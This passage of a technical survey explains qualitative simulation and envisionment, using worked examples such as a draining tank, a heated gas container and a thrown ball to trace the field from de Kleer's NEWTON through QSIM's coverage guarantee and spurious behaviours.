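# Qualitative simulation and envisionment: coarse descriptions of a system's possible behaviours

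## What a qualitative description says and what it leaves out

Qualitative simulation is an artificial intelligence technique for working out what a physical system could do when people know its structure but not its numerical values. An ordinary simulation needs a number for every flow rate, mass and starting level, and it returns one course of events. A qualitative simulation needs only the direction in which each quantity is changing and where it lies relative to a few important values, and it returns a set of possible courses. Researchers wrote the first such programs in the late 1970s and the 1980s, guided by human common sense about things like bathtubs and kettles. Even for systems of moderate size, these sets often grew too large to use, and much of the later research concerns ways to merge the possibilities into coarser descriptions without losing any that could really happen. The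 same problem has since arisen with controllers made of trained neural networks.

*Qualitative simulation and related approaches for the analysis of dynamic systems* (de Jong, 2004) gives two common reasons for doing without numbers. In some fields, the numbers aren't available. A biochemist, for example, may know that a reaction is fast without being able to measure its rate. In other cases, exact numbers aren't needed. An engineer with a faulty pump can consider whether a leak could explain the low pressure before working out the size of the leak.

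### A tank with an open drain

Take a tank with a tap running into it at a constant rate and an open drain at the bottom. It starts empty, and the more water it holds, the faster water leaves. Write *a* for the amount of water, *i* for the inflow, *o* for the outflow and *n* for the net flow. Then

da/dt = n = i − o, with o = f(a),

where f is some function that equals zero for an empty tank and rises as *a* rises. Nobody has measured f, the inflow or the tank's capacity.

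An ordinary differential equation needs an exact formula for f. Leaving f unspecified gives a *qualitative differential equation* (QDE), a set of constraints that represents a family of ordinary differential equations. Kuipers (2001), in *Qualitative Simulation*, describes the tank with four constraints: outflow rises with amount, outflow and net flow add up to inflow, net flow is the rate of change of the amount, and inflow is constant.

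A *landmark* is a named value of a quantity at which something important changes. The amount of water in the tank has only two landmarks, zero and full. "Full" can be a landmark even though nobody knows how many litres it stands for, because the reasoning uses only the fact that it is above zero. The inflow also has a landmark, its own constant rate, whatever that is. The net flow's landmark is zero, where the tank stops gaining water.

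A *qualitative value* consists of a quantity's position, either at a landmark or between two landmarks, and its direction of change (increasing, steady or decreasing). The level in a tank has the same qualitative value when the tank is a quarter full and filling as when it is three quarters full and filling. A *qualitative state* is the set of qualitative values of all the variables, either at a moment or over a period in which none of those values changes.

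Very little information settles the starting state. The tank is empty, so the outflow is zero and the net flow equals the inflow, which is positive. The amount is therefore increasing. That makes the outflow increase as well, and since the inflow stays constant, the net flow must be decreasing. A moment later the amount has left zero and lies between zero and full, with every direction as before. One possible continuation looks like this:

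| Variable | At the start | While the tank fills | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | zero, increasing | between zero and full, increasing | between zero and full, steady |
| Outflow | zero, increasing | above zero, increasing | above zero, steady |
| Inflow | its constant rate, steady | its constant rate, steady | its constant rate, steady |
| Net flow | above zero, decreasing | above zero, decreasing | zero, steady |

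A sequence of states like this is a *behaviour*. In this one the level settles below the rim, but the constraints allow other endings. As the tank fills, the amount of water rises towards full and the net flow falls towards zero, and the model does not determine which gets there first. That depends on how the outflow from a full tank, f(full), compares with the inflow, *i*. If f(full) is larger than *i*, the net flow reaches zero first and the level settles below the rim. If the two are equal, the level settles exactly at the rim. If f(full) is smaller, the tank is still gaining water when it fills, and it overflows. The simulation stops there because none of the four constraints covers water running over the rim.

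If f is smooth, the level "settles" only in the sense that it approaches its resting value without reaching it in finite time. Kuipers (1986), in *Qualitative Simulation*, handles this by treating infinity as a landmark like any other, so such an approach can still end in a definite final state.

### One run and a family of runs

Giving the quantities numerical values removes the branching. Suppose the tank holds 100 litres and the drain removes a tenth of the contents per minute. With the tap at 4 litres a minute, the contents rise towards 40 litres and level off. At 12 litres a minute, the tank fills in about 18 minutes and spills. At exactly 10, the level approaches the rim but never passes it. Each numerical run follows one tank with one tap setting, so even after a thousand runs, someone would still have to judge whether they included the awkward cases.

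The qualitative prediction holds for the whole family of tanks, whatever their size and whether the outflow grows in proportion to the water above the drain or more and more slowly. Forbus (1996) notes in *Qualitative Reasoning* that a single qualitative state can likewise stand for infinitely many numerical ones. Because the prediction covers the whole family, it gives a three-way answer rather than a single outcome.

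A modeller can take a middle course between the two by supplying rough numbers. In his 2001 article, Kuipers gives the tank a capacity between 80 and 100 units, an inflow between 4 and 8, and a band within which the unknown drain curve must lie. The program then calculates that the amount must settle between 5.15 and 56.7 units, which rules out both an overflow and a tank that settles exactly full. Even the weakest drain in the band lets out 8 units, the maximum inflow, once the tank holds 56.7. So whatever the true curve within the band, a tank holding 80 or more would lose water faster than the tap could supply it.

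A branch can therefore be useful because it shows which quantities to compare. Forbus gives the example of water heating on a stove, where the water may reach the stove's temperature or boil first. A designer who sees this ambiguity knows to keep the heating element well above the boiling point in an electric kettle and well below it in a drink warmer. For the tank, the quantities to compare are f(full) and the inflow.

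The behaviour "settles below the rim" gives no times or distances, so it fits a tank that stops a finger's width from spilling as well as one that is barely wet. The prediction also gives no likelihoods. It lists settling exactly at the rim on equal terms with overflowing, although settling there requires two unrelated numbers to be equal, which almost never happens. Kuipers stresses that a model rests on a closed-world assumption, meaning that it excludes whatever it does not explicitly include. If a rag might block the drain and no constraint allows for that, none of the three behaviours will show it.

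### Trees and graphs

A program can store the three behaviours as a *behaviour tree*. The root is the starting state. It leads to a single state, in which the tank is partly full and filling, and that state branches into three final states. Each path from the root to a final state is one behaviour.

Trees become awkward when a system returns to an earlier state. Forbus describes a bouncing ball, which falls, strikes the floor, rises, and falls again in the same qualitative state as at the start. A program that represents this as a tree must repeat the same states for every bounce. An *envisionment* is instead a graph that contains each distinct state once, with arrows for the possible transitions, so the bouncing becomes a loop. An envisionment may be total, with every state the model permits, or attainable, with only those reachable from a given start. A total envisionment of the tank would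 also include a tank that starts above its resting level and drains down to it.

The graph saves space by recording only which state can follow which, not how the system reached its current state. To find out whether each bounce is lower than the last, a program has to name the height of each peak as a new landmark and compare them. The states then stop repeating, and Forbus points out that the graph may become infinite.

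In robotics and video games, "behaviour tree" means a control program. Its leaves are actions and tests, its inner nodes set the order in which to try them, and a robot runs through the tree repeatedly to choose its next move. In qualitative simulation, a behaviour tree is a description that nothing executes. Its nodes are states of the system under study, and its branches are alternative futures.

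### Missing behaviours and impossible ones

A list of predicted behaviours can be wrong in two ways. It can omit something that a real tank in the family would do, as it would if the overflow were missing from the list. It can also include a *spurious behaviour*, which no tank in the family could produce, such as a level that comes to rest and then starts to rise again with the tap and drain untouched.

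The single filling of the tank produces neither error, because each of the three behaviours occurs for some combination of tap, drain and capacity. Spurious behaviours appear easily in longer sequences of events. Suppose someone empties the tank and lets it fill again from the same tap. A program that checks only whether each state can follow the one before it will find three possible endings for each filling, and so nine combinations. Six are impossible, because the same tap and drain must bring the same tank to the same end both times. Struss (1988), in *Reasons and Filters for Spurious Behaviors*, attributes spurious behaviours largely to programs that join parts of different systems' behaviours, or parts of different runs of one system, in this way.

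When a list of possible behaviours is used to find hazards, leaving out a real behaviour is more dangerous than including a spurious one. An engineer who wants to put electrical equipment under the tank will install it if the list wrongly omits the overflow, because the two remaining outcomes are harmless. If the list wrongly includes an overflow, the engineer only spends an afternoon checking the drain. A list that contains every real behaviour rules out an overflow if none of its behaviours includes one, but a listed overflow shows only that the tank might overflow, since that behaviour could be spurious. Forbus cites work by Catino that used qualitative simulation to look for hazards by putting faults into a model of a chemical plant and tracing the indirect consequences of each. If such an analysis misses a consequence, nobody goes on to study that hazard.

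QSIM, the widely used simulation algorithm that Kuipers published in 1986, comes with a proof that it misses no real behaviour. But in *Improved Infinity Filtering in Qualitative Simulation* (1998), Say found and corrected an error in the algorithm's multiplication check that had made it discard some real solutions.

Spurious behaviours can still do harm. A list of every conceivable sequence of states omits nothing but is useless, and an engineer who has investigated many false alarms may ignore the next one. Hall (1988), in *Spurious Behaviors in Qualitative Prediction*, thought the proliferation of spurious behaviours in QSIM serious enough to propose a different approach to prediction. A spurious overflow could also mislead someone who needs the tank to be able to spill, say into a relief channel, by suggesting that it can when it can't. No program can avoid spurious predictions for every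 model if it keeps to QSIM's vocabulary for models and behaviours and never misses a real behaviour. *Causes of Ineradicable Spurious Predictions in Qualitative Simulation*, by Yilmaz and Say, starts from this result.

### "Sound" and "complete"

The literature uses the standard names for these two properties in opposite senses. In most papers on QSIM, a simulator is "sound" if it misses no real behaviour and "incomplete" if it predicts some spurious ones. This seems backwards to many readers, and de Jong notes that the usage is disputed.

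The terms "sound" and "incomplete" come from logic. Kuipers's 1993 retrospective, *Qualitative Simulation*, treats the simulator as a theorem prover. For the tank, the theorem would be that, given these constraints and this starting state, the level settles below the rim, settles at it, or overflows. An "or" statement is true if at least one of its parts is true, so adding a spurious behaviour leaves the theorem true, but omitting a possible one can make it false. A prover that yields only true theorems is sound, so a simulator that omits no possible behaviour is also called sound. If one of the listed behaviours is spurious, the prover has failed to find a shorter and stronger theorem, which is what logicians mean by incompleteness.

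Mallory, Porter and Kuipers (1996), in *Comprehending Complex Behavior Graphs through Abstraction*, use "soundness" and "completeness" the other way round. They merge some of the states in a finished graph to make a smaller one. By "completeness" they mean that every path in the original graph has a counterpart in the smaller one, and by "soundness" that every path in the smaller graph has a counterpart in the original. They also compare the smaller graph with the original graph rather than with the physical system, so a merger that is both sound and complete in their sense will preserve any spurious behaviour in the original.

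Kuipers has written on both sides of this divide. Even in the opening of his 2001 article, which belongs to the QSIM tradition, he promises "a provably complete set of possible behaviors". From here on, *coverage guarantee* means a guarantee that every real behaviour matches some predicted one.

| Property | Most QSIM papers | Mallory and colleagues, for merged graphs | Term from here on |
|---|---|---|---|
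| Nothing real is missing | soundness | completeness | coverage guarantee |
| Nothing impossible is present | completeness | soundness | no spurious behaviours |

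## Envisionment as a graph of every possible state, 1977 to 1984

Johan de Kleer invented envisioning while writing NEWTON, a program to solve textbook mechanics problems. Many existing problem-solvers could work problems that people find difficult but failed on easier versions of the same problems. De Kleer set out to fix this in *Multiple Representations of Knowledge in a Mechanics Problem-Solver* (1977). Equations are of little use when the right answer is "it obviously can't do that", so NEWTON first worked out qualitatively everything an object might do, and used equations only when this left the question open.

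### A block on a track

*Will it Reach the Top?* (Bundy, 1978) describes how NEWTON handled a problem about a block sliding without friction. The block starts from rest at the top of a dip. The track runs down to a lowest point, then up two successive slopes to an edge. The problem is to determine whether the block reaches the edge.

NEWTON recorded only the direction of the block's motion and the shape of the track beneath it. It had 11 rules for what could happen next, one of which was that a block moving up an incline may keep sliding up. Applying the rules repeatedly gave a tree of possible motions. The descent has only one possible continuation. On the first upward slope, the block may keep going, or it may slide back and end up oscillating about the lowest point. The same two outcomes are possible on the second slope, and a block that gets past both slopes goes over the edge.

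The tree is enough to answer some questions. In none of its branches does the block stop for good halfway up a slope, so the answer to "could it come to rest there?" is no. The question about the edge is harder because some branches reach it and others don't. NEWTON attached a quantitative test to each fork for this purpose. Without friction, a block released at height h₀ has a speed v at height h given by

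v² = 2g(h₀ − h),

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The block can reach the edge only if the edge is no higher than the starting point. The qualitative pass had shown where the outcome was in doubt, and so which speeds to calculate.

Bundy admired this but thought some of the work was irrelevant. To find out whether the block reaches the edge, a program needs only the branch that leads there, and Bundy's own program, MECHO, built only that branch. It collected the conditions for the block to keep going and tested them at the end. Bundy conceded that this works only for a question with a definite target. If someone asks what happens next, a program has to build the whole tree.

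NEWTON's tree soon gave way to a graph, a step that Forbus's survey *Qualitative Physics* associates with FROB, his program for balls bouncing around a two-dimensional scene. In a graph, a program can find the final states by looking for nodes with no outgoing arrow. FROB could also use the graph to rule out possibilities. When two balls were both moving left, it reported that they might collide and listed where. Once the user added that one ball never reached a certain surface, the balls had no possible place in common, so FROB concluded that they could not collide.

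### Adding signs

In *Foundations of Envisioning*, de Kleer and Brown (1982) extended the method from moving blocks to devices. Their program, ENVISION, could analyse thermal, fluid, electrical and mechanical devices, and they wanted it to explain causally how a device works. The user supplied a network of components, each with local laws, and the program combined them.

These laws used only signs. Write [x] for the sign of x, which is +, 0 or −. Multiplying signs always gives a definite answer, but adding them doesn't:

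| [x] + [y] | [y] is + | [y] is 0 | [y] is − |
|---|---|---|---|
| **[x] is +** | + | + | ? |
| **[x] is 0** | + | 0 | − |
| **[x] is −** | ? | − | − |

The question marks are unavoidable because adding a positive number to a negative one can give a positive, zero or negative result, as in 5 + (−3), 3 + (−3) and 3 + (−5). A program has to consider all three possibilities in this case.

Ordinary algebra also becomes unreliable. If x and y are both positive, x + y − y is simply x, which is positive. Evaluating the same expression with signs means adding + to +, which gives +, and then adding −, which gives "?". Two ways of writing one equation can therefore give different amounts of information, so it is better to simplify before replacing numbers with signs.

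De Kleer and Brown (1984), in *A qualitative physics based on confluences*, used the name *confluence* for an equation between signs. A confluence for a valve is

[∂P] + [∂A] − [∂Q] = 0,

where P is the pressure across the valve, A the area open to flow and Q the flow, and ∂ stands for a change. If the pressure rises and the area stays the same, the flow must rise. If the pressure rises while someone partly closes the valve, the flow may rise, fall or stay the same.

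A program solves a device's many confluences by passing known signs from one to the next. Sometimes this stalls because two unknowns depend on each other, and the program must then guess a sign and look for a contradiction. Dormoy (1987), in *Assembling a Device*, showed that this guessing was often unnecessary, because combining the confluences beforehand can give new ones from which the unknown signs follow directly.

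### A complete envisionment of a heated container

A small example from Kuipers (1982), *Getting the Envisionment Right*, shows the whole procedure. A closed container of gas receives heat from a source and loses heat to the air. The gas has temperature T, the source has a constant temperature S, and the air has a lower constant temperature A. Kuipers started with T between A and S. Allowing T to start at any value gives a total envisionment.

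The first step is to choose which signs to track. Two temperature differences matter. The sign of S − T gives the direction of heat flow between the source and the gas, and the sign of T − A gives the direction of heat flow between the gas and the air.

Under the model's constraints, the inflow from the source has the same sign as S − T, and the outflow to the air has the same sign as T − A. The net flow is the inflow minus the outflow, and its sign is the direction in which T changes. The differences S − T and T − A add up to S − A, which is positive.

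The third step is to list the consistent states. Two differences with three possible signs each make nine combinations. Four are impossible because the two differences must have a positive sum: zero with zero, zero with minus, minus with zero, and minus with minus. The other five correspond to temperature ranges. In four of these ranges, the net flow has a definite sign. In the fifth, between A and S, both flows are positive, so their difference can be plus, zero or minus. This range therefore splits into three states, which makes seven states in all.

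| State | Gas temperature | Inflow | Outflow | Net flow | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | below the air's | + | − | +, warming | 2 |
| 2 | equal to the air's | + | 0 | +, warming | 3 |
| 3 | between the two | + | + | +, warming | 4 |
| 4 | between the two | + | + | 0, steady | none |
| 5 | between the two | + | + | −, cooling | 4 |
| 6 | equal to the source's | 0 | + | −, cooling | 5 |
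| 7 | above the source's | − | + | −, cooling | 6 |

The last step is to draw an arrow from each state to any state that can directly follow it. A quantity that changes continuously can't go from + to − without passing through zero, which rules out most of the arrows. In state 3, for example, the gas is warming towards the source's temperature. State 3 can't lead directly to state 6, where the gas is cooling, because the temperature would first have to be steady. The inflow is falling and the outflow is rising, so the net flow must be falling towards zero. The only successor is therefore state 4, where the temperature is steady. Both flows are then steady too, and nothing changes again.

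The description "the gas is between the two temperatures" fits states 3, 4 and 5. Kuipers's program started from this description, split into three branches and joined them again when all three reached the same steady state. If the gas starts at the air's temperature, it is warming when it enters the middle range, and continuity rules out states 4 and 5 as the next state, leaving only state 3.

Kuipers's program failed on its first attempt. Its original model also included the temperature differences and both flows as separate variables, which made six changing quantities. The program couldn't determine that all six would reach their limits together, and there were too many possible cases to pursue. It succeeded after replacing the whole chain of constraints with the single constraint that the net flow falls as the temperature rises. The program could also name the temperature at which the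 gas settles, a landmark that a fixed list of signs doesn't contain.

### Processes instead of components

A network of components suits an electronic circuit, whose parts stay the same. It suits a pan of boiling water less well, because the water eventually boils away and the network would have to lose a component. Choosing the components can also require already knowing roughly what the system will do. Forbus gives the example of pushing a block, which behaves like a mass on a table, a stiff spring against a wall, and a damper under water.

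*Qualitative Process Theory* (Forbus, 1984) builds models out of processes such as flowing, heating and boiling. Each process has conditions under which it is active and influences that it then exerts. For example, liquid flows from one container to another when an open path connects them and the pressure is higher in the first. The flow decreases the amount in the first container and increases the amount in the second. The modeller writes this description once, and the program finds every place where it applies.

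Forbus also replaced single signs with a *quantity space*, a set of inequalities between a quantity and the values it needs to be compared with. A sign compares a quantity with only one reference value, which is not enough for a tank connected to two others whose pressures are also changing. A quantity space can also leave an ordering unknown until it matters, such as whether a stove is hotter than the boiling point of the water on it.

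A program works out how a quantity changes by adding up the influences on it, under the closed-world assumption that the model includes them all. Forbus's *QPE* (1988) gives the example of a container with one pipe to each of two neighbours. Each pipe can carry water in, carry it out or carry none, so nine combinations of flows are possible. The amount of water rises if both pipes bring water in and falls if both take it out. If one brings water in and the other takes it out, the program is again adding plus to minus and has to branch three ways unless it has information about which flow is larger.

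Forbus wrote two programs that turn such models into envisionments. The earlier one, GIZMO, produces an attainable envisionment from a given starting state. It finds the active processes, works out the direction of change of every quantity and looks for inequalities that are about to change. For example, if one quantity is below another but gaining on it, the two may become equal. GIZMO follows each such change to a new state, repeats the procedure there, and merges states that look identical.

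The later program, QPE, instead constructs every consistent combination of conditions first and then looks for transitions among them, which gives a total envisionment. For a can of water on a stove, it found two heat flows and one boiling process that might occur. It then identified seven single changes that could move the can from one state to another, including the water reaching its boiling point, steam appearing and the liquid running out. The finished graph had 19 states.

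QPE also grouped states that had the same objects, active processes and directions of change. Forbus thought these groups were a natural summary of the envisionment, since many questions don't depend on how the states within a group differ.

### The cost of listing every state

A total envisionment can be far larger than anyone needs. A system with n variables, each with three possible signs and three directions of change, has 9ⁿ combinations before any constraints are applied, or about 3.5 billion for ten variables. In the heated container, the attainable envisionment for gas that starts at the air's temperature has three states, and the total envisionment has seven.

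Forbus ran both of his programs on four problems, with QPE set to draw roughly the same distinctions as GIZMO:

| Problem | GIZMO, attainable: states | GIZMO: seconds | QPE, total: states | QPE: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two containers | 3 | 231 | 6 | 33 |
| Boiling | 6 | 210 | 19 | 43 |
| Three containers | 14 | 1,131 | 32 | 148 |
| Four blobs | 89 | 3,176 | 159 | 801 |

The total envisionments have about two to three times as many states, yet QPE finished sooner every time and was about 13 times faster per state on average. QPE worked out each local result once, such as the effect of two opposing flows, and reused it wherever it applied, whereas GIZMO repeated its reasoning in every state. Forbus had also written GIZMO to explore the theory rather than to run fast. The comparison therefore doesn't show that total envisionments take little computation.

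The time needed to compute an envisionment depends heavily on how many distinctions the program draws. When QPE compared every pair of opposing flows in the three-container problem, the number of states rose only from 32 to 44, but the run time rose from 148 to 703 seconds. With the same setting, QPE ran for hours on the four-blob problem and generated more than 5,200 states before someone stopped the machine. Forbus recommended starting with a coarse envisionment, using it to find the interesting behaviours, and drawing finer distinctions only for those.

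A total envisionment is still useful when the starting state is unknown. For example, a program that reads gauges in a power plant has to work out which state the plant is in, so it can't begin from that state. Building the full graph also tests a model in obscure cases that its author might not think of. But Forbus thought envisioning was a poor choice for quick predictions while a system is running, because it means writing out every possibility in advance.

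### Filling in states on request

DeCoste and Collins (1991), in *IQE*, took a middle course that also addresses Bundy's complaint about unnecessary branches. Their incremental envisioner works with partial states, which specify only some facts, and adds detail to a state only when a question requires it.

IQE checks whether a system can get from a partially described starting state to a goal. It works out what must be true next, whatever the missing details are. This gives a single successor, also partial, and repeating the step gives a chain that never branches. If the chain settles into a steady state or a cycle without reaching any state compatible with the goal, the goal is unreachable. If the chain does reach a compatible state, the goal may be reachable, or the description may be too vague to rule it out. IQE then adds detail to a state in the chain and tries again.

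In the heated container example, this could spare a program from splitting the middle range into warming, steady and cooling. To prove that gas cooler than the source can never become hotter than it, the program needs to check only the moment when the two temperatures are equal. At that moment no heat flows in from the source and some flows out to the air, so the gas is cooling and can't become hotter than the source. DeCoste and Collins give no run times, so it is unclear how much their method saves on large systems. The saving also depends on which details the program adds, a choice they describe as a trade-off between gaining information and creating more branches.

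### The conjecture about paths

These programs all check states and transitions locally. Each state must satisfy the constraints, and each transition between states must respect continuity. De Kleer and Brown believed in 1984 that these local checks were enough. According to Forbus, they claimed that every real behaviour follows some path through the envisionment and that every such path is a physically possible behaviour.

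The claim holds for the heated container, since real gas can follow each path through its seven states. It does not hold for every system, as Kuipers showed with a counterexample in 1986, so an envisionment can contain spurious behaviours.

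## QSIM and the guarantee that no real behaviour is missed, 1985 to 1986

Kuipers, like others in the field, had hoped to prove de Kleer and Brown's claim in full. In *The Limits of Qualitative Simulation* (1985), he reported that qualitative simulation can cover every real behaviour but may also predict spurious ones. His 1986 journal article gives the full definitions and proofs.

Both results concern QSIM, a new algorithm that replaced Kuipers's earlier program ENV, which had become unwieldy. His research assistant, Christopher Eliot, suggested that the new program generate every possible next change and then filter out the inconsistent combinations. Kuipers later recalled that they both got the idea from a film of David Waltz's program, which interprets line drawings by the same kind of elimination. On examples with between 3 and 16 variables, QSIM ran 30 to 60 times faster than ENV.

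### Functions and moments

A proof that no real behaviour is missing has to specify what counts as a real behaviour. Kuipers treats each quantity as a function of time over an interval, and calls the function *reasonable* if it meets four conditions:

- It is continuous over the whole interval.
- Its derivative exists and is continuous everywhere between the endpoints.
- It has only finitely many critical points, such as peaks and troughs, in any bounded stretch of time.
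- Its derivative approaches a limit at each endpoint.

The third condition excludes functions such as t² sin(1/t), which swings infinitely often as t approaches zero, so no list of states could record every swing. Times and values may be infinite, so a water level that settles only in the limit is still reasonable. Because a sine wave that runs forever approaches no limit and so isn't reasonable, QSIM describes an endless oscillation as a finite stretch that returns to its starting state.

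The landmarks of a reasonable function include zero, its first and last values, and its value at every critical point. A *distinguished time-point* is a moment when the function reaches or leaves a landmark. For the height of a ball thrown from the ground, these are the throw, the peak and the landing. If a quantity stays at a landmark, only the start and end of the stay are distinguished time-points.

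A qualitative value can't change between two neighbouring distinguished time-points. A function can't cross a landmark without equalling it at some moment, or reverse direction without its derivative passing through zero, and either event would create another distinguished time-point in between. A behaviour therefore alternates between distinguished time-points and the intervals between them. Forbus, and de Kleer and Brown, had sometimes needed several successive states within a single instant of "mythical" time. Kuipers used ordinary real-number time, which let him apply standard theorems of calculus.

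Those theorems limit what can come next. Suppose that a quantity is increasing between two landmarks. At the next time-point it may:

- reach the upper landmark and be steady there
- reach the upper landmark while still increasing
- still be increasing between the two landmarks, because some other variable caused the time-point
- become steady somewhere between them, at a value that then becomes a new landmark.

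A quantity that is steady at a landmark may stay there, rise or fall over the following interval. One that is increasing at a landmark must be above it immediately afterwards. QSIM stores all such transitions in a table, and no qualitative value has more than four successors.

### From an equation to constraints

QSIM has six types of constraint:

| Constraint | Meaning at every time t |
|---|---|
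| ADD(f, g, h) | f(t) + g(t) = h(t) |
| MULT(f, g, h) | f(t) × g(t) = h(t) |
| MINUS(f, g) | f(t) = −g(t) |
| DERIV(f, g) | f′(t) = g(t) |
| M⁺(f, g) | f(t) = H(g(t)), where H is some function with positive slope |
| M⁻(f, g) | f(t) = H(g(t)), where H is some function with negative slope |

H must stay the same throughout the behaviour. Its slope may be zero only at the ends of its range. Cubing, for example, doesn't qualify over a range that includes both negative and positive numbers, because its slope is zero at zero.

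This definition is stronger than a confluence, which only requires two quantities to change in the same direction. Under M⁺, if g returns to an earlier value, f must also return to the value it had then. Kuipers's proof relies on this stronger definition.

To turn an ordinary differential equation into constraints, one names each of its parts. Kuipers's example is

u″ − u′ + arctan(ku) = 0.

| Equation | Constraint |
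|---|---|
| f₁ = u′ | DERIV(u, f₁) |
| f₂ = f₁′ | DERIV(f₁, f₂) |
| f₃ = ku | MULT(k, u, f₃) |
| f₄ = arctan f₃ | M⁺(f₃, f₄) |
| f₂ − f₁ + f₄ = 0 | ADD(f₂, f₄, f₁) |

Four of the five constraints are equivalent to their equations. The fifth, the M⁺ constraint, loses information because arctan is only one of infinitely many increasing functions. Any solution of the original equation satisfies all five constraints, but so does any solution of the equation with f₃ + f₃³ in place of arctan f₃. Kuipers proved that this procedure works for any equation built from addition, multiplication, negation and functions whose slope is continuous and never zero.

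A constraint can also record *corresponding values*, which are landmarks that its variables have reached at the same moment. Suppose that f, g and h in an ADD constraint once equalled p, q and r together. Then p + q = r, and subtracting this from f + g = h gives

(f − p) + (g − q) = h − r.

If all three variables are now above these landmarks and decreasing towards them, each may or may not reach its landmark at the next moment, which makes eight combinations. None of the three differences can be negative, so h reaches r exactly when f reaches p and g reaches q. QSIM deletes the four combinations that violate this condition.

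### One cycle with a ball in the air

QSIM keeps a list of states whose successors it hasn't yet worked out. At first this list contains only the initial state. The program then repeats six steps until the list is empty or it reaches a limit on its resources:

1. Take a state from the list.
2. Look up the possible transitions for each variable.
3. For each constraint, form every combination (or *tuple*) of its variables' transitions, and delete the tuples that violate the constraint.
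4. Compare constraints that share a variable. Delete a tuple if it gives that variable a transition that no remaining tuple of the other constraint gives it.
5. Assemble the remaining tuples in every way that gives each variable exactly one transition, and create a new state from each assembly.
6. Delete a new state if nothing has changed, link it back if it exactly repeats an earlier state on its path, and end the behaviour there if some variable has become infinite. Put the other new states on the list.

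For example, a ball thrown straight up has height Y, velocity V and acceleration A. Its constraints are DERIV(Y, V) and DERIV(V, A), with A fixed at a negative value g. Just after the throw, the height is positive and increasing, the velocity is positive and decreasing, and the acceleration is steady at g.

The acceleration can only stay as it is. The velocity has four possible transitions: it may become steady at zero, pass through zero while still decreasing, remain positive and decreasing, or become steady at a new positive value. Leaving aside infinite heights, the height has two: it may keep increasing or become steady at a new landmark.

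In step 3, the constraint DERIV(V, A) allows only a decreasing velocity, because the acceleration is negative. This removes two of its four tuples. The constraint DERIV(Y, V) has eight tuples:

| Height | Velocity | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| still increasing | zero, steady | deleted in step 3, because an increasing height needs a positive velocity |
| still increasing | zero, decreasing | deleted in step 3 for the same reason |
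| still increasing | positive, decreasing | deleted in step 6, because nothing has changed |
| still increasing | positive, steady | deleted in step 4, because DERIV(V, A) allows no steady velocity |
| steady at a new landmark | zero, steady | deleted in step 4 for the same reason |
| steady at a new landmark | zero, decreasing | **kept** |
| steady at a new landmark | positive, decreasing | deleted in step 3, because a steady height needs zero velocity |
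| steady at a new landmark | positive, steady | deleted in step 3 for the same reason |

The only successor is a state in which the height is steady at a new landmark, Ymax, while the velocity is zero and decreasing. The model didn't include a maximum height, so the program has inferred one. In the next cycle, the table of transitions allows the height to stay at Ymax, rise or fall. The velocity can only drop below zero, so the height must fall.

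Filtering transitions before combining them saves much work. With p variables there may be 4ᵖ combinations of transitions, but step 2 produces at most 4p individual transitions. On a Symbolics 3600, a mid-1980s computer, a medical model with 16 variables and 14 constraints took about a second.

The filters can't always keep the number of successors small. Suppose three variables are all positive and increasing, the second is the derivative of the first, and the third is the derivative of the second. Each may or may not reach its next landmark at the next moment, and no constraint excludes any of the eight combinations. Step 6 removes the one in which nothing happens, leaving seven successors. A chain of p variables has 2ᵖ combinations. This is *event-order branching*, in which a program must list every order in which events could happen. Another source of extra successors is *chatter*, endless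 branching over a variable's direction of change when only continuity limits it.

### The coverage theorem

Theorem 5.2 of the 1986 article is the coverage guarantee. It applies to an ordinary differential equation with given starting conditions and a reasonable solution u. When QSIM runs on the equation converted into constraints and the starting conditions converted into a qualitative state, the resulting tree contains at least one behaviour that is satisfied by u together with the functions for the parts of the equation.

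For a solution to satisfy a behaviour, it must be possible to assign an actual time to each of the behaviour's time-points and an actual number to each of its landmarks, keeping both in order, so that the solution has the right qualitative value at every time-point and over every interval between them.

The proof follows a solution down the tree. The solution matches the initial state, because that state came from the solution's starting conditions. Suppose it has matched some path so far. Its next change must be among the transitions found in step 2, because the table lists every transition a reasonable function can make. Step 3 can't delete this change, because the solution satisfies every constraint. Step 4 deletes only tuples that could never form part of a complete state, and step 5 assembles all those that remain. Step 6 discards only states that the tree already represents or that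 have no successors. So the solution's next state is always in the tree.

The theorem has several conditions:

- The equation must contain only the permitted operations and functions. A modeller who needs a function that both rises and falls, such as cosine, has to split it into rising and falling sections at its peaks and troughs.
- The solution must be reasonable, which excludes sudden jumps and infinitely fast oscillation.
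- The initial qualitative state must correctly describe the real starting conditions.
- The constraints must hold for as long as the behaviour lasts. Kuipers allows a variable to have range limits, such as the capacity of a tank, beyond which the constraints no longer apply.
- The program must use only filters that provably delete nothing real. Kuipers calls this version "pure" QSIM. He lists optional extras that fall outside it, such as a rule that no physical quantity ever becomes infinite.
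- The simulation must finish. If the program reaches its resource limit, some behaviours in the tree are only beginnings, and a hazard may lie beyond the point where they stop. Shults and Kuipers (1997), in *Proving properties of continuous systems*, state the theorem only for a closed tree, one with no state still waiting for successors.

The theorem also compares the tree only with solutions of equations, so it doesn't cover a machine that the constraints describe incorrectly.

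The condition on filters turned out to be easy to break. The error that Say corrected in 1998 arises when someone pulls a small rock straight up at constant speed beside a lamppost. The lamp is at height h and stands a distance d to the left of the rock's starting point. When the rock is at height Y, its shadow lies a distance X to the right of that point, where

X × (h − Y) = d × Y.

As the rock reaches the lamp's height, the shadow runs off to infinity. QSIM checked multiplication constraints by comparing signs in the product rule:

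X × (h − Y)′ + X′ × (h − Y) = (d × Y)′.

At that moment the first term is negative, because X is positive and h − Y is decreasing. The second term need not be zero, because h − Y is zero but the shadow's speed X′ is infinite. The program took it to be zero, which made the left side negative while the right side was positive. It therefore deleted the only real behaviour and reported that the model was inconsistent. Say's corrected filter passes a tuple whenever a term might be infinity times zero, unless other constraints determine the term's value.

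When the conditions hold and the tree contains only one behaviour, that behaviour must be the real one. Kuipers gives the example of a U-tube, two tanks joined at the bottom by a thin tube. The water is at rest until someone pours more into tank A. If the model leaves out overflow, QSIM predicts a single behaviour. The level in A falls and the level in B rises until the flow stops, with both levels higher than before the pouring. This holds for tanks of any shape and any amount of added water.

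That argument assumes the constraints are consistent. If they contradict each other, no system satisfies them, and the theorem guarantees nothing about the behaviours the program lists. A modeller can rule this out by writing one ordinary differential equation that fits the constraints.

### A spring with no friction

Theorem 5.3 states that QSIM predicts spurious behaviours for some models. Kuipers proved it with a block attached to a spring on a frictionless surface. The block's displacement from its resting position is X, its velocity is V and its acceleration is A. The constraints are DERIV(X, V), DERIV(V, A) and M⁻(A, X), where zero acceleration corresponds to zero displacement. Together they amount to

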